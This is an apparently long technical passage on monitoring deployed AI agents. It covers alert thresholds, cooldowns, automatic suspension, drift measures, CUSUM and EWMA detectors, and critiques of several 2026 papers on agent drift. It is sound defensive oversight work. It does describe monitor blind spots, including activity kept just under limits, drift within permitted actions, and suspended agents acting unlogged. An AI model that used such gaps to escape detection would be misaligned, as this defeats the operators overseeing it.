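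A rule that counts high windows within a longer period handles intermittent activity better than one that requires consecutive high windows. *Merlion* (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021) describes such a rule for a time-series analysis library. The system can require two high scores within a short period, such as an hour, before it alerts anyone. If anomalies typically last two hours, it then suppresses further alerts for two hours. Salesforce's *merlion.post_process package* lists these figures as the defaults.

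Applied to the 1.44 million daily tests, the Merlion rule would produce about 30 false alarms a day if windows were independent. That is ten times as many as requiring two consecutive windows would produce, but the rule would catch an attacker who was active only in every other window. During the two-hour loop it would send one alert, at 10:10. Bhatnagar and colleagues write that such steps often raise precision greatly without causing more missed anomalies. Whether they do depends on how long anomalies last, and suppressing alerts for two hours is risky for an agent that can do serious damage in ten minutes.

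### Clearing an alert

Some monitors keep an alert open until the measure returns to normal. If the same threshold opens and closes the alert, a count that stays near it can produce a series of alerts. Suppose the customer-records agent makes 37, 34, 36, 33, 38 and 29 calls in successive windows. With a single limit of 35, the monitor opens three alerts in half an hour. It opens only one if it waits for the count to fall to 30 or below before closing the alert.

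Another remedy is to delay closing the alert. Prometheus' *Alerting rules* describes a setting that keeps an alert active for a chosen time after its condition was last true. The delay also keeps a gap in the data from being mistaken for a recovery. With either remedy, an open alert can hide a second incident under the same rule, as a cooldown can.

### Paired windows

A long window can keep an alert active long after the problem has ended. Google solves this by alerting only when the rate exceeds the same threshold over both a long window and a short one a twelfth as long.

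Google first pairs a one-hour window with a five-minute window. For a service that is allowed to fail 0.1% of its requests, the alert fires when the failure rate is above 1.44% in both windows. That is 14.4 times the sustainable rate and would use 2% of the month's allowed failures in an hour. In Google's example, the service fails 15% of requests for ten minutes. The short window crosses the limit immediately, and the alert fires when the long window crosses it about five minutes later. Five minutes after the failures stop, the short window falls below the limit and the alert ends. With only the long window, the alert would have stayed active for an hour.

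The same design works for action counts. The customer-records agent averages 240 calls an hour during the day, with a standard deviation of about 17 if windows are independent. A 3σ limit is 292 calls an hour, or an average of just over 24 per five-minute window. An attacker who adds ten calls per window would usually stay under the old limit of 35 per window, but would raise the hourly count to about 300 after half an hour. If the attack lasted an hour, the hourly count would stay above 292 for about another half hour, while the five-minute count would usually return to normal in the next window.

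The short window is there to end the alert promptly. It adds little evidence of an attack, because ordinary windows often hold more than 24 calls. Correlation between windows would make the hourly standard deviation larger than 17, so the operator should measure the standard deviation from hourly counts.

Google adds a second pair of time windows, six hours and 30 minutes, with a lower limit to catch slower problems. A severe failure can cross both limits, so these rules still need an alert cooldown or grouping. When traffic is light, a single failure can trigger the rules, just as a single denial can at night. Google suggests combining related services, and an operator could pool the night-time denials of agents that do the same job.

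An error budget allows some failures. That is reasonable for slow replies or ordinary denials, but a single export of the whole customer list is a serious incident and needs its own rule.

### Graded responses

A monitor can respond to an anomaly by logging it, notifying someone, slowing the agent down or suspending it. Suppose a faulty customer-records agent makes 12 calls a minute instead of 4, and nobody resolves the problem for four hours:

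| Response | Calls in the next four hours | Cost if the alert is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 2,880 | Almost none |
| Notify | 2,880 | About twenty minutes of an analyst's time |
| Slow to 4 calls a minute | 960 | Support staff wait during busy spells |
| Suspend | 0 | All lookups stop |

Slowing an agent is often a good compromise because ordinary work can continue, but the monitor must then count attempted calls as well as completed ones. Otherwise the limit of 4 calls a minute would make the faulty agent look normal.

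In *Watching the Watchers*, Trent proposes logging a warning at 80% of the expected threshold, and slowing the agent and alerting an operator above 150%. If the agent behaved maliciously or entered an infinite loop, the system would revoke its credentials and stop it. With a limit of 35 calls, logging would start at 28 calls and slowing at 53. The customer-records agent reaches 28 calls about ten times on an ordinary day.

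mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog, describes another graded response. When more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit restricts what the agent can do until it recovers. If denials count as violations, the customer-records agent would be under restriction almost permanently, because its normal deny rate is 4%. Restrictions must also match the danger. The toolkit gives its least trusted agents read-only access, which would prevent a bad refund but would not stop anyone from copying customer records.

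### Suspending an agent or waiting for a person

Cohorte's *Kill Switches* argues that people are too slow to act as an emergency stop, since a runaway agent could spend $1,000 within minutes. Its tool suspends an agent automatically when a measure passes a fixed limit, such as spending of $5 a minute. At that rate, an agent would spend $1,200 if nobody stopped it for four hours. These limits are separate from the z-score rules, which only send alerts. This is sensible because an unusual count may be harmless.

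The case for automatic suspension depends on the alert's precision, the harm per hour, the length of the wait and the cost of a wrong suspension. It is worthwhile when

precision × harm per hour × hours of waiting > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong suspension

Suppose a misbehaving agent does $500 of harm an hour, a person takes four hours to respond, and a wrong suspension costs $300. The break-even precision is then 300 / (2,000 + 300), or 13%. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, a 3σ alert falls well below this and would wrongly suspend each agent about twice a day. A 4σ alert has a precision of 66% under the normal curve but only 9% with heavier tails. A 5σ alert is above break-even in both cases. If an analyst can respond within 15 minutes, the break-even precision rises to 71%, so an operator may want to suspend agents automatically at night but not when the team is at work.

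The harm from a wrong suspension also depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that only reads records can usually start again. One that has paid a refund but not yet recorded it may leave the accounts inconsistent, and a later attempt could pay the customer twice. mosiddi describes a system that reverses the completed steps when a later step fails. In the post's example, the agent drafts an email, sends it and then updates a customer database. If the update fails, the system can issue a correction but cannot unsend the email. For agents that change data, it is safer to suspend between tasks unless the next action could do more harm than an unfinished task.

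A suspension must actually stop the agent. In Cohorte's tool, the monitor discards any event from a suspended agent, but the application has to check separately whether the agent may act. If a developer forgets that check, the agent could keep working while its actions go unlogged. Cohorte advises operators to suspend single agents instead of the whole system, but one of its own examples stops every agent when any one of them passes 50,000 events.

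AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that manual isolation can leave an agent running for hours, and that an agent can restart with the same permissions if the operator stops its process without revoking its credentials. AWS recommends an automated sequence that saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, denies all its permissions, and then notifies dependent workflows so that they can switch to a fallback.

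A timed block suits a loop or a temporary outage because work resumes automatically. It works poorly against stolen credentials, since the attacker only has to wait. For those cases, AWS advises requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return to service. This prevents a hasty restart, but it also makes a mistaken suspension more disruptive, particularly at night, when the second approver may be asleep.

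## Behavioural drift and how it is measured

An agent can change what it does without making more calls or having more of them denied. Suppose 80% of the customer-records agent's calls read a record, 15% search for a customer and 5% export a file that its permissions allow. A month later, the shares are 70%, 15% and 15%. The agent still averages 20 calls per five minutes by day, so its z-scores look normal. The policy layer allows the exports, so the deny rate doesn't change either. But the agent now exports about 430 files in a twelve-hour day instead of 144.

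Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts. It can be good or bad, planned or unplanned. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent can drift within its permitted actions without triggering a denial, and illustrates this with a simulated agent that changes how often it calls each of six tools.

Drift can be abrupt. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that conducts job interviews and found that its overall reliability score changed in a few steps over five months.

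### What drift is not

A spike ends by itself, such as when lookups surge during a product recall and return to normal once it is over. The first unusual window is not enough to tell a spike from the start of a drift. Detectors such as CUSUM and EWMA suit drift better than a single z-score because they combine evidence from many windows.

Behavioural drift is also distinct from falling output quality. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compared 6,000 runs of a tool-using system with and without an added component. The component moved behaviour about 5% away from the baseline, but the success rate stayed between 74.4% and 74.7%. This comparison is only descriptive, because the paper withdraws an earlier significance test that could not be reproduced from the data. Output quality can also fall without a change in the agent's actions. For example, an agent may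 read the same records as before but start giving customers the wrong balance.

If customers start asking for more copies of their documents, the agent will export more files even though it handles each request as it always has. The increase in the log is real, but it comes from a change in what customers request.

The way an agent is measured can change as well. If a developer renames "read record" to "get record", a monitor will report that the agent has abandoned one tool for another. Zhang and Esposito found that a reviewer who joined in May scored their interview agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did on the same batches. The raw scores showed almost no trend, but after correcting for who did the scoring, the researchers found that the agent was improving by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. A language model used as a judge can also change. *A Diagnostic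 Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an identical test gave opposite results a month apart.

### Hard cases

A model upgrade causes drift if the agent then responds differently to the same requests, even if it responds better. An update to the software around the model can also cause drift. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the coding agent Qwen Code, two releases raised token use by 139% and 182%. Both passed all the automated checks, none of which measured token use.

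Adding a tool almost always causes drift, because the agent will make some of its calls to that tool instead of the others. The operator already knows the cause and date of that drift, so it is more useful to check whether anything else changed at the same time.

An agent with a growing memory can drift even if nobody has installed anything, and the change may be an improvement. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026) describes one line in Claude Code's instruction file that stopped the agent from trying to run an unavailable test program. The agent made that mistake in all five sessions before the line was added and in none of the five sessions with it.

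An agent's behaviour has not drifted if only its tasks change with the season. For example, exports may rise at the end of every quarter because managers want reports, while the agent handles each report as before. Comparing these exports with those from the end of the previous quarter would show no drift, but comparing them with an ordinary month's would raise a false alarm.

### Comparing the mix of tools

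The chi-squared test measures whether a change in the mix of tools is larger than chance would explain:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The table applies it to one daytime hour after the shift, with 240 calls.

| Tool | Expected calls | Observed calls | Contribution to X² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | 192 | 168 | 3 |
| Search | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Export | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 51 |

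If an agent has three tools and its mix of tool use has not changed, the value exceeds 5.99 in 5% of tests and 9.21 in 1%, according to the critical values in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026). A value of 51 would occur by chance about once in a hundred billion tests.

The contributions also show where the change happened. Ba suggests reporting any category that accounts for more than twice an equal share of the signal, or two-thirds when there are three categories. Here export accounts for 94%.

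The test misses the same shift in a single five-minute window, where 14 reads, 3 searches and 3 exports give an X² of only 4.25. The critical values are also unreliable for so few calls, because they require an expected count of at least five in every category. Exports normally make up 5% of calls, so the test needs at least 100 calls, which take 25 minutes by day and more than four hours at night.

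Large samples create the opposite problem, because even small changes can be statistically significant. Over a full day of 2,880 calls, a rise in exports from 5% to 6%, with reads down by the same amount, gives an X² of 6.1, which is significant at the 5% level but may not be worth investigating.

These calculations treat the baseline shares as exact, which is reasonable for two weeks of data. If the baseline also covered only one hour, the monitor should compare both hours with their pooled average, and X² would fall from 51 to 13.6. In an example from Ba, which uses a related measure with five categories and two samples of equal size, treating the baseline as exact raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 31.5%.

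The test also assumes that calls are independent. If one request leads to six reads in a row, X² will be too high. Counting tasks that include an export, instead of counting each export, reduces this error.

### Measuring the size of the change

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two mixes are. It compares each with the midpoint between them:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

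Here p is a tool's old share, q is its new share and m is the average of the two. In the example, m is 75% for read, 15% for search and 10% for export. Search contributes zero because its share has not changed.

- Old mix: 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0170
- New mix: 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.75) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.0125

The divergence is the average of these two numbers, or about 0.015. It is zero for identical mixes and ln 2 (about 0.693) for mixes with no tool in common. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the square root of the divergence is a true distance, so an operator can compare the changes between several dates.

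Unlike X², the divergence does not grow with the number of calls. But it is unreliable in small samples, where chance alone pushes it above zero. Even if the mix has not changed, a window of 20 calls diverges from the baseline by about 0.016 on average, slightly more than the real shift does. With 240 calls, the average is about 0.001, so the real shift stands out.

The Jensen–Shannon measure still works when a tool is absent from the baseline, whereas the chi-squared formula with a fixed baseline would divide by zero. Ba therefore recommends Jensen–Shannon when some categories are rare.

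Many companies use a related measure, the Population Stability Index, and call a value from 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change. The export shift scores 0.12. Ba points out that these limits have no statistical justification, because the values that chance alone can produce depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes.

### Order, parameters and text

The mix of tools an agent uses does not show the order in which it calls them. Suppose the agent used to search for a customer, read the record and then export it, but now exports a file before searching and reading. Each tool still makes up a third of the calls, so both measures above are zero.

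Edit distance detects the difference by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here the distance is 2, because one sequence becomes the other by inserting an export at the start and deleting the one at the end. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer sequence makes short and long tasks easier to compare, and here gives 0.67. Ordinary tasks also differ from one another, so the monitor should compare a new sequence's distance from old ones with the usual distance between old ones.

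An agent can also use the same tools in the same order but change the parameters, which are the inputs it gives each tool. Suppose three typical exports contained 40, 50 and 60 records, and three recent ones contained 10, 50 and 90. The mean is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation has risen from about 8 to about 33. For parameters with a few fixed options, such as "private" and "public", the operator can compare the share of each option, as with tools.

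The last measure works on text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of difference is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the short lists a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product a · b is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each list has Euclidean length 5. The cosine distance is therefore 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more. This measure can detect changes in the tone or subject of an agent's replies, but the monitor needs access to their text.

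### Agent Drift and its stability index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) combines many such measures into one score for multi-agent systems. Rath defines agent drift as a progressive degradation, which excludes harmless changes, and divides it into three types. Semantic drift is a departure from the original intent of a task. Coordination drift is a breakdown in how agents share work or reach agreement. Behavioural drift, in Rath's narrower sense, is the appearance of new strategies, such as storing results in the chat history instead of the memory tool.

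The Agent Stability Index has twelve parts:

| Group | Weight | Parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs (embeddings); similarity of reasoning steps (edit distance); match between confidence and accuracy (Jensen–Shannon) |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools (chi-squared); order of calls (edit distance); parameter values (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed per handover; how closely each agent keeps to its role |
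| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in reply length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Each part runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The parts within a group have equal weight. The first 20 interactions form the baseline. The system computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

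This design could easily miss the change in the customer-records agent. The choice of tools has a weight of 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08, so even if that score fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.92. If all three tool-usage parts fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. An operator who uses a combined index should also set alerts on its parts. The baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. If each interaction were one tool call, the baseline would contain only one export on average.

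Rath's results all come from 847 simulated workflows. Signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These numbers reflect the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much damage it does. Drifting systems also needed three times as much human intervention, but that comparison is partly circular because the intervention rate is one of the twelve parts of the index. The paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, so readers could think Rath studied working systems.

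The index is best read as a list of things to measure. Its weights and threshold have no support from real logs.

### Memories that change tool parameters

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested real models in invented scenarios to see whether an agent's memories of a user's personal habits would affect professional tasks where those habits are irrelevant. In one scenario, remembering that a user skims novels leads an agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before it merges a large product catalogue.

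Dabas and colleagues built 105 scenarios across seven professional fields and five traits, such as impatience and extreme thrift. Each model ran every scenario five times with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed the trait. They then counted how many of the important parameters changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of these parameters got worse with the trait memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

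The comparison with neutral memories is a strength because it separates the effect of the trait from the effect of having any memories at all. But the high rates describe a worst case, since an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the drift as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate how common the problem is. Some memories also shared words with the tool's options. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

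The researchers also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having parameters at risk. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools, using copies of the tool descriptions so that no real action took place. When told to ignore irrelevant memories, GPT-5.4 still produced worse parameters 33% of the time, down from 50%.

The tool stayed the same in every test, so velocity, deny rate and the mix of tools could all look normal while the agent skipped a safety check. The log in the running example would not show the skipped check either, because it has no column for parameters. Adding the few parameters that affect safety, such as the number of records in an export and whether the file is public, would fix this without storing whole requests.

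### Nautilus Compass

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a detector for coding agents that forget a user's instructions during long sessions. It uses embeddings to compare each new prompt with two sets of example sentences, one describing good habits and the other describing past mistakes. The score is

drift score = mean similarity to the three closest good examples − mean similarity to the three closest bad examples

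A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, and so does a similarity of 0.538 or more to any single bad example. Suppose the three closest good examples have similarities of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and the three closest bad ones have 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. The score is 0.50 − 0.53 = −0.03, which is just above the −0.032 threshold. The detector still sends an alert because the closest bad example's similarity, 0.56, is above 0.538.

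Wang set these thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts, half good and half bad, and the detector reached an AUC of 0.92 on the same prompts. The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad prompt as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang had raised the AUC from 0.84 by using prompts that the detector got wrong to write ten new bad examples, and acknowledges that 0.92 is therefore not a fair estimate for new prompts. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the results will follow later, so the figure has no support in the paper.

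The test set was also far from ordinary use, because half of its prompts were bad. At its best setting, the detector classified 84% of the test prompts correctly. If it were 84% accurate on both good and bad prompts, and 1% of real prompts were bad, only about 5% of its alerts would be correct.

A more basic limitation is that the detector scores the user's messages rather than the agent's actions. If the customer-records agent starts exporting three times as many files in response to the same requests, the score will not change. Messages from the surrounding software can also trigger the detector, and Wang estimates that filtering them out removed about 80% of false alerts. The detector may be useful for reminding an agent of past mistakes, but it does not measure behavioural drift as defined here.

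### From a drift score to a cause

A drift score measures the size of a change, and a harmless change can be larger than a dangerous one. Suppose the operator gives the customer-records agent a new tool for checking deliveries, and the agent uses it for 10% of its calls while the other tools' shares shrink in proportion. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.036, more than twice the 0.015 from the tripling of exports. Someone has to find out what caused a change and what it led to before they can judge it.

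Four kinds of record help with the first part:

| Record | What to check |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Whether the model or the software around it changed just before the shift |
| Prompt | Edits to the agent's instructions, and new entries in its memory |
| Policy | New permissions, tools or rules |
| Task mix | Whether the agent acts differently within each type of task |

The task mix is often the most informative. Suppose the customer-records agent answers questions and prepares reports:

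| Task type | Read | Search | Export | Share of calls before | Share of calls after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 84% | 15% | 1% | 90% | 65% |
| Reports | 44% | 15% | 41% | 10% | 35% |

These figures produce exactly the shift from 80%, 15% and 5% to 70%, 15% and 15%. The agent handles each type of task as it did before, and all the extra exports come from more report work. That rules out behavioural drift but not an attack, since someone with a stolen account could be requesting the reports. If exports had instead risen in the question tasks, the operator would look at the other three records.

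Even good records may not show why an agent's behaviour changed. Zhang and Esposito had a log of every software release for their interview agent, but the largest jump in its scores came seven weeks after the preceding release. They could not tell whether someone had changed an unlogged setting, the supplier had updated the model, or different people were applying for jobs. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer rule out a change as large as the one its biggest release had brought. The estimate is rough, ranging from one to 21 weeks.

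An unchanged name is weak evidence that a model has stayed the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that providers often change deployed models without telling users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

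Replaying a fixed set of requests removes the effect of changing tasks. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of these requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. If 18 of 200 stored requests have a different outcome, the share is 9%. Some of that may be chance, because in tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version gave a different result in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. The operator should therefore replay the requests twice on the old version first to measure this variation, and then read the cases that changed. The replays should use test data so that no real files leave the company.

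## Detectors that add up small deviations

The z-score rule tests each window separately. If the customer-records agent makes 27 calls in every daytime window for two hours, each window has a z-score of only 1.4. The monitor sends no alert, even though chance alone would almost never produce 24 such windows in a row.

Suppose the agent's daytime average rises by one standard deviation, from 20 calls to 25, because someone with stolen credentials copies five extra records per window. A count must still pass 35 to trigger an alert, and 35 is now two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of windows get that high, so the average wait for an alert is 44 windows, or 3 hours and 40 minutes. The attacker copies 220 records in that time.

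An operator could add rules that react to several moderately high windows. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, warns that such rules shorten the delay but make false alarms much more frequent. It recommends detectors that combine the current value with past ones. The two best known are CUSUM and EWMA, which factories have used for decades.

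### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed their usual level. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. After each window, the monitor computes

S = max(0, S + z − k)

and sends an alert when S > h. Here z is the window's z-score and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts every time, so that ordinary variation does not build up. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. Without that floor, a quiet week would produce a large negative total, and a later rise would have to cancel it before it could trigger an alert.

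The table uses the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5. It shows ten windows, all from after the agent's average has risen to about 25 calls.

| Window | Calls | z | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 26 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 19 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 29 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 29 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
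| 10 | 28 | 1.6 | 5.8 (alert) |

No count is above 30, so the z-score rule would have sent no alert.

The analyst who receives the alert can also use the total, S, to estimate when the change began and how large it is. S was last at zero ten windows ago, so the change probably began about then, and the analyst can check the log for an update or a new login about 50 minutes before the alert. The average z-score since that point is k + S/10, or 1.08, which is 5.4 extra calls per window.

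To detect falls as well, the monitor keeps a second total, updated as max(0, S − z − k). If day and night have separate baselines, both totals can carry over from day to night, because each z-score is already adjusted for the time of day.

The best k depends on the size of the change the operator wants to catch. Bourazas's university lecture *Statistical Process Control* (2026) sets k to half that size, so k = 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. With this choice, CUSUM detects such a rise sooner on average than any other rule that takes equally long to raise a false alarm.

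### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of windows before a detector raises an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, an article from a maker of statistical software, gives it for a 3σ rule and for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both detect rises and falls. Here are some of its figures, applied to the customer-records agent:

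| New average | Change in standard deviations | Windows until an alert, 3σ rule | Windows until an alert, CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 calls | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 21.25 | 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 22.5 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 25 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 35 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

After a rise to 25 calls, CUSUM takes 52 minutes on average to raise an alarm, compared with 3 hours and 40 minutes for the 3σ rule, so the attacker copies 52 records instead of 220. CUSUM also raises slightly fewer false alarms. The 3σ rule is faster for rises above about 2.5 standard deviations, so an operator may want to use CUSUM for small lasting changes and a high single-window limit, such as 4σ, for bursts.

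The 3σ figures follow directly from the normal curve. The CUSUM figures are harder to calculate, but a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund comes close:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the change minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For a rise of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives 10.3 windows. With no change, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938 windows for a total that detects only rises. Using a second total to detect falls halves this to 469.

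JMP's text exaggerates the advantage of CUSUM by comparing detection times for changes of different sizes. The figure of 119 samples for the 3σ rule is for a change of 0.6 standard deviations, while the figure of about 10 for CUSUM is for a change of one standard deviation. For a change of 0.6, the approximation gives about 26 samples for CUSUM.

Individual delays also vary widely around the average. Under the 3σ rule, half of all rises to 25 calls trigger an alert within about 30 windows, but one in ten goes more than 100 windows, or over eight hours, without one.

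### EWMA

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is an average in which recent windows count more than old ones. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university notes, Roberts introduced it for process monitoring in 1959 under the name "geometric moving average". After each window, the monitor computes

E = λ × x + (1 − λ) × E

where x is the new count and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest count has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. E starts at the baseline mean of 20.

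E varies much less than single counts, so its limit can be much closer to the mean. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a software manual, gives a formula that simplifies here to

limit = mean ± L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

With λ = 0.2, the square root is exactly one third, so setting L = 3 puts the upper limit one standard deviation above the mean, at 25 calls. The exact limits are narrower at first, because E has had little time to move away from its starting value, and widen towards one standard deviation from the mean.

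For the ten counts in the CUSUM table, E is 20.6, 22.5, 22.2, 22.9, 22.2, 23.5, 24.2, 23.8, 24.8 and 25.5. EWMA also sends its alert in the tenth window. Over many such changes, it performs similarly to CUSUM. On average, it sends an alert after about 560 windows if the rate hasn't changed, and about 11 windows after a rise to 25 calls.

EWMA is easier to explain than CUSUM because E is in calls per window, so an operator can plot it beside the counts. However, a quiet spell can pull E below its usual level, which delays detection of a later rise. If E has drifted down to 17, it must climb eight calls to reach the limit instead of five. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total for rises never falls below zero.

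### Settings for many agents

An average run length of 465 windows is a little over three twelve-hour days. A company with 1,000 copies of the customer-records agent has 144,000 daytime windows a day, so CUSUM with h = 5 would produce about 310 false alarms in them. Raising h reduces this number. The table compares each setting of h with a single-window threshold that produces equally many false alarms, and the delays are for a rise to 25 calls. It uses Siegmund's approximation for h = 8 and h = 10.

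| h | False alarms a day | CUSUM delay | Equivalent single-window threshold | Its delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | about 310 | 52 minutes | 3.1σ | over 4 hours |
| 8 | about 15 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 3.9σ | about 42 hours |
| 10 | about 2 | 1 hour 42 minutes | 4.3σ | about 200 hours |

Adding 1 to h makes false alarms roughly 2.7 times rarer and adds only two windows of delay. With a single-window threshold, making false alarms rarer multiplies the delay, because a window must reach the higher limit on its own. This is the strongest argument for using CUSUM to detect small lasting changes across a large number of agents.

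These figures hold only if counts follow a normal curve, windows are independent and the baseline is correct. CUSUM is more sensitive than a single-window rule to errors in the last two assumptions, because it adds up the deviations those errors cause. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 between successive windows would cut the run length from 465 windows to a few dozen. A baseline mean 1.25 calls too low would cut it to 139, since every ordinary window would look like a small rise. An operator should therefore choose h by running CUSUM over several weeks of the agent's log and counting the alerts.

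Like the z-score rule, CUSUM would also raise an alert for every agent affected by the two-hour product recall.

### AMDM

Shukla's Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM) combines several of these methods. It tracks about 15 measures of an agent system, such as response time, cost and user feedback, and converts each one to a z-score using a rolling mean and standard deviation, by default over 80 steps. It then combines the z-scores into five scores for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost.

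AMDM compares each of the five scores with an EWMA of that score and raises an alert if the difference is too large. It also tests all five together with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. For two z-scores a and b with correlation r, its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a is the z-score for an agent's tool calls, b is the z-score for customers' requests, and r is 0.8. If a and b are both 2, as they might be during the recall, D² is 4.4. If a is 2 and b is −2, D² is 40. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit for two measures is 9.2, so only the second combination triggers an alert. An agent that makes more calls while customers make fewer requests deserves attention, but neither z-score alone would pass a threshold of 3.

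On simulated streams in which agents departed from their goals, Shukla reports these averages over ten runs:

| Method | Detection delay | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA alone | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The paper's text does not match these results. It states that, across all types of anomaly, AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds and 1.6 to 3.3 seconds faster than EWMA alone, but the table gives gains of 6.7 and 4.2 seconds. For safety violations, the text reports delays of 4.2 and 11.7 seconds, a gain of 7.5 seconds, which is also outside the stated ranges. Until someone reproduces the experiment, it is safer to conclude only that AMDM did better than the simpler methods in its author's simulation.

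AMDM also adds the current score to the EWMA before comparing the score with it, the same mistake as counting a window in its own baseline. With the default λ of 0.25, the average absorbs a quarter of any jump, so the measured deviation is three-quarters of the real one. A threshold of 3 standard deviations then works like a threshold of 4.

AMDM's use of the EWMA as its baseline is a bigger problem for slow changes. The EWMA detector described earlier compares a smoothed count with a fixed mean, so a lasting rise keeps pushing the smoothed count towards the limit. In AMDM the average follows the score, so a lasting rise appears at 75% of its size in the first step, 56% in the second and 42% in the third. If a score climbs steadily by 0.05 standard deviations per step, the measured deviation never exceeds 0.15. The formula suggests that this part of the method mainly detects jumps, although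 Shukla writes that it "responds effectively to gradual drift". In the simulated test of gradual drift, AMDM reached a detection rate of 90% only at a false-positive rate of 10%, which would mean about 29 false alarms a day for one agent with five-minute windows.

Several studies from 2026 have since tested related detectors on the output of real models, although none of them tested AMDM itself.

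### Checking after every observation

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring a deployed model as the kind of problem Page studied. The operator chooses a score, estimates its usual behaviour and raises an alarm when the score departs from that behaviour for long enough. Xie also points out that ordinary guarantees can fail when people use a system repeatedly and choose when to look at the results.

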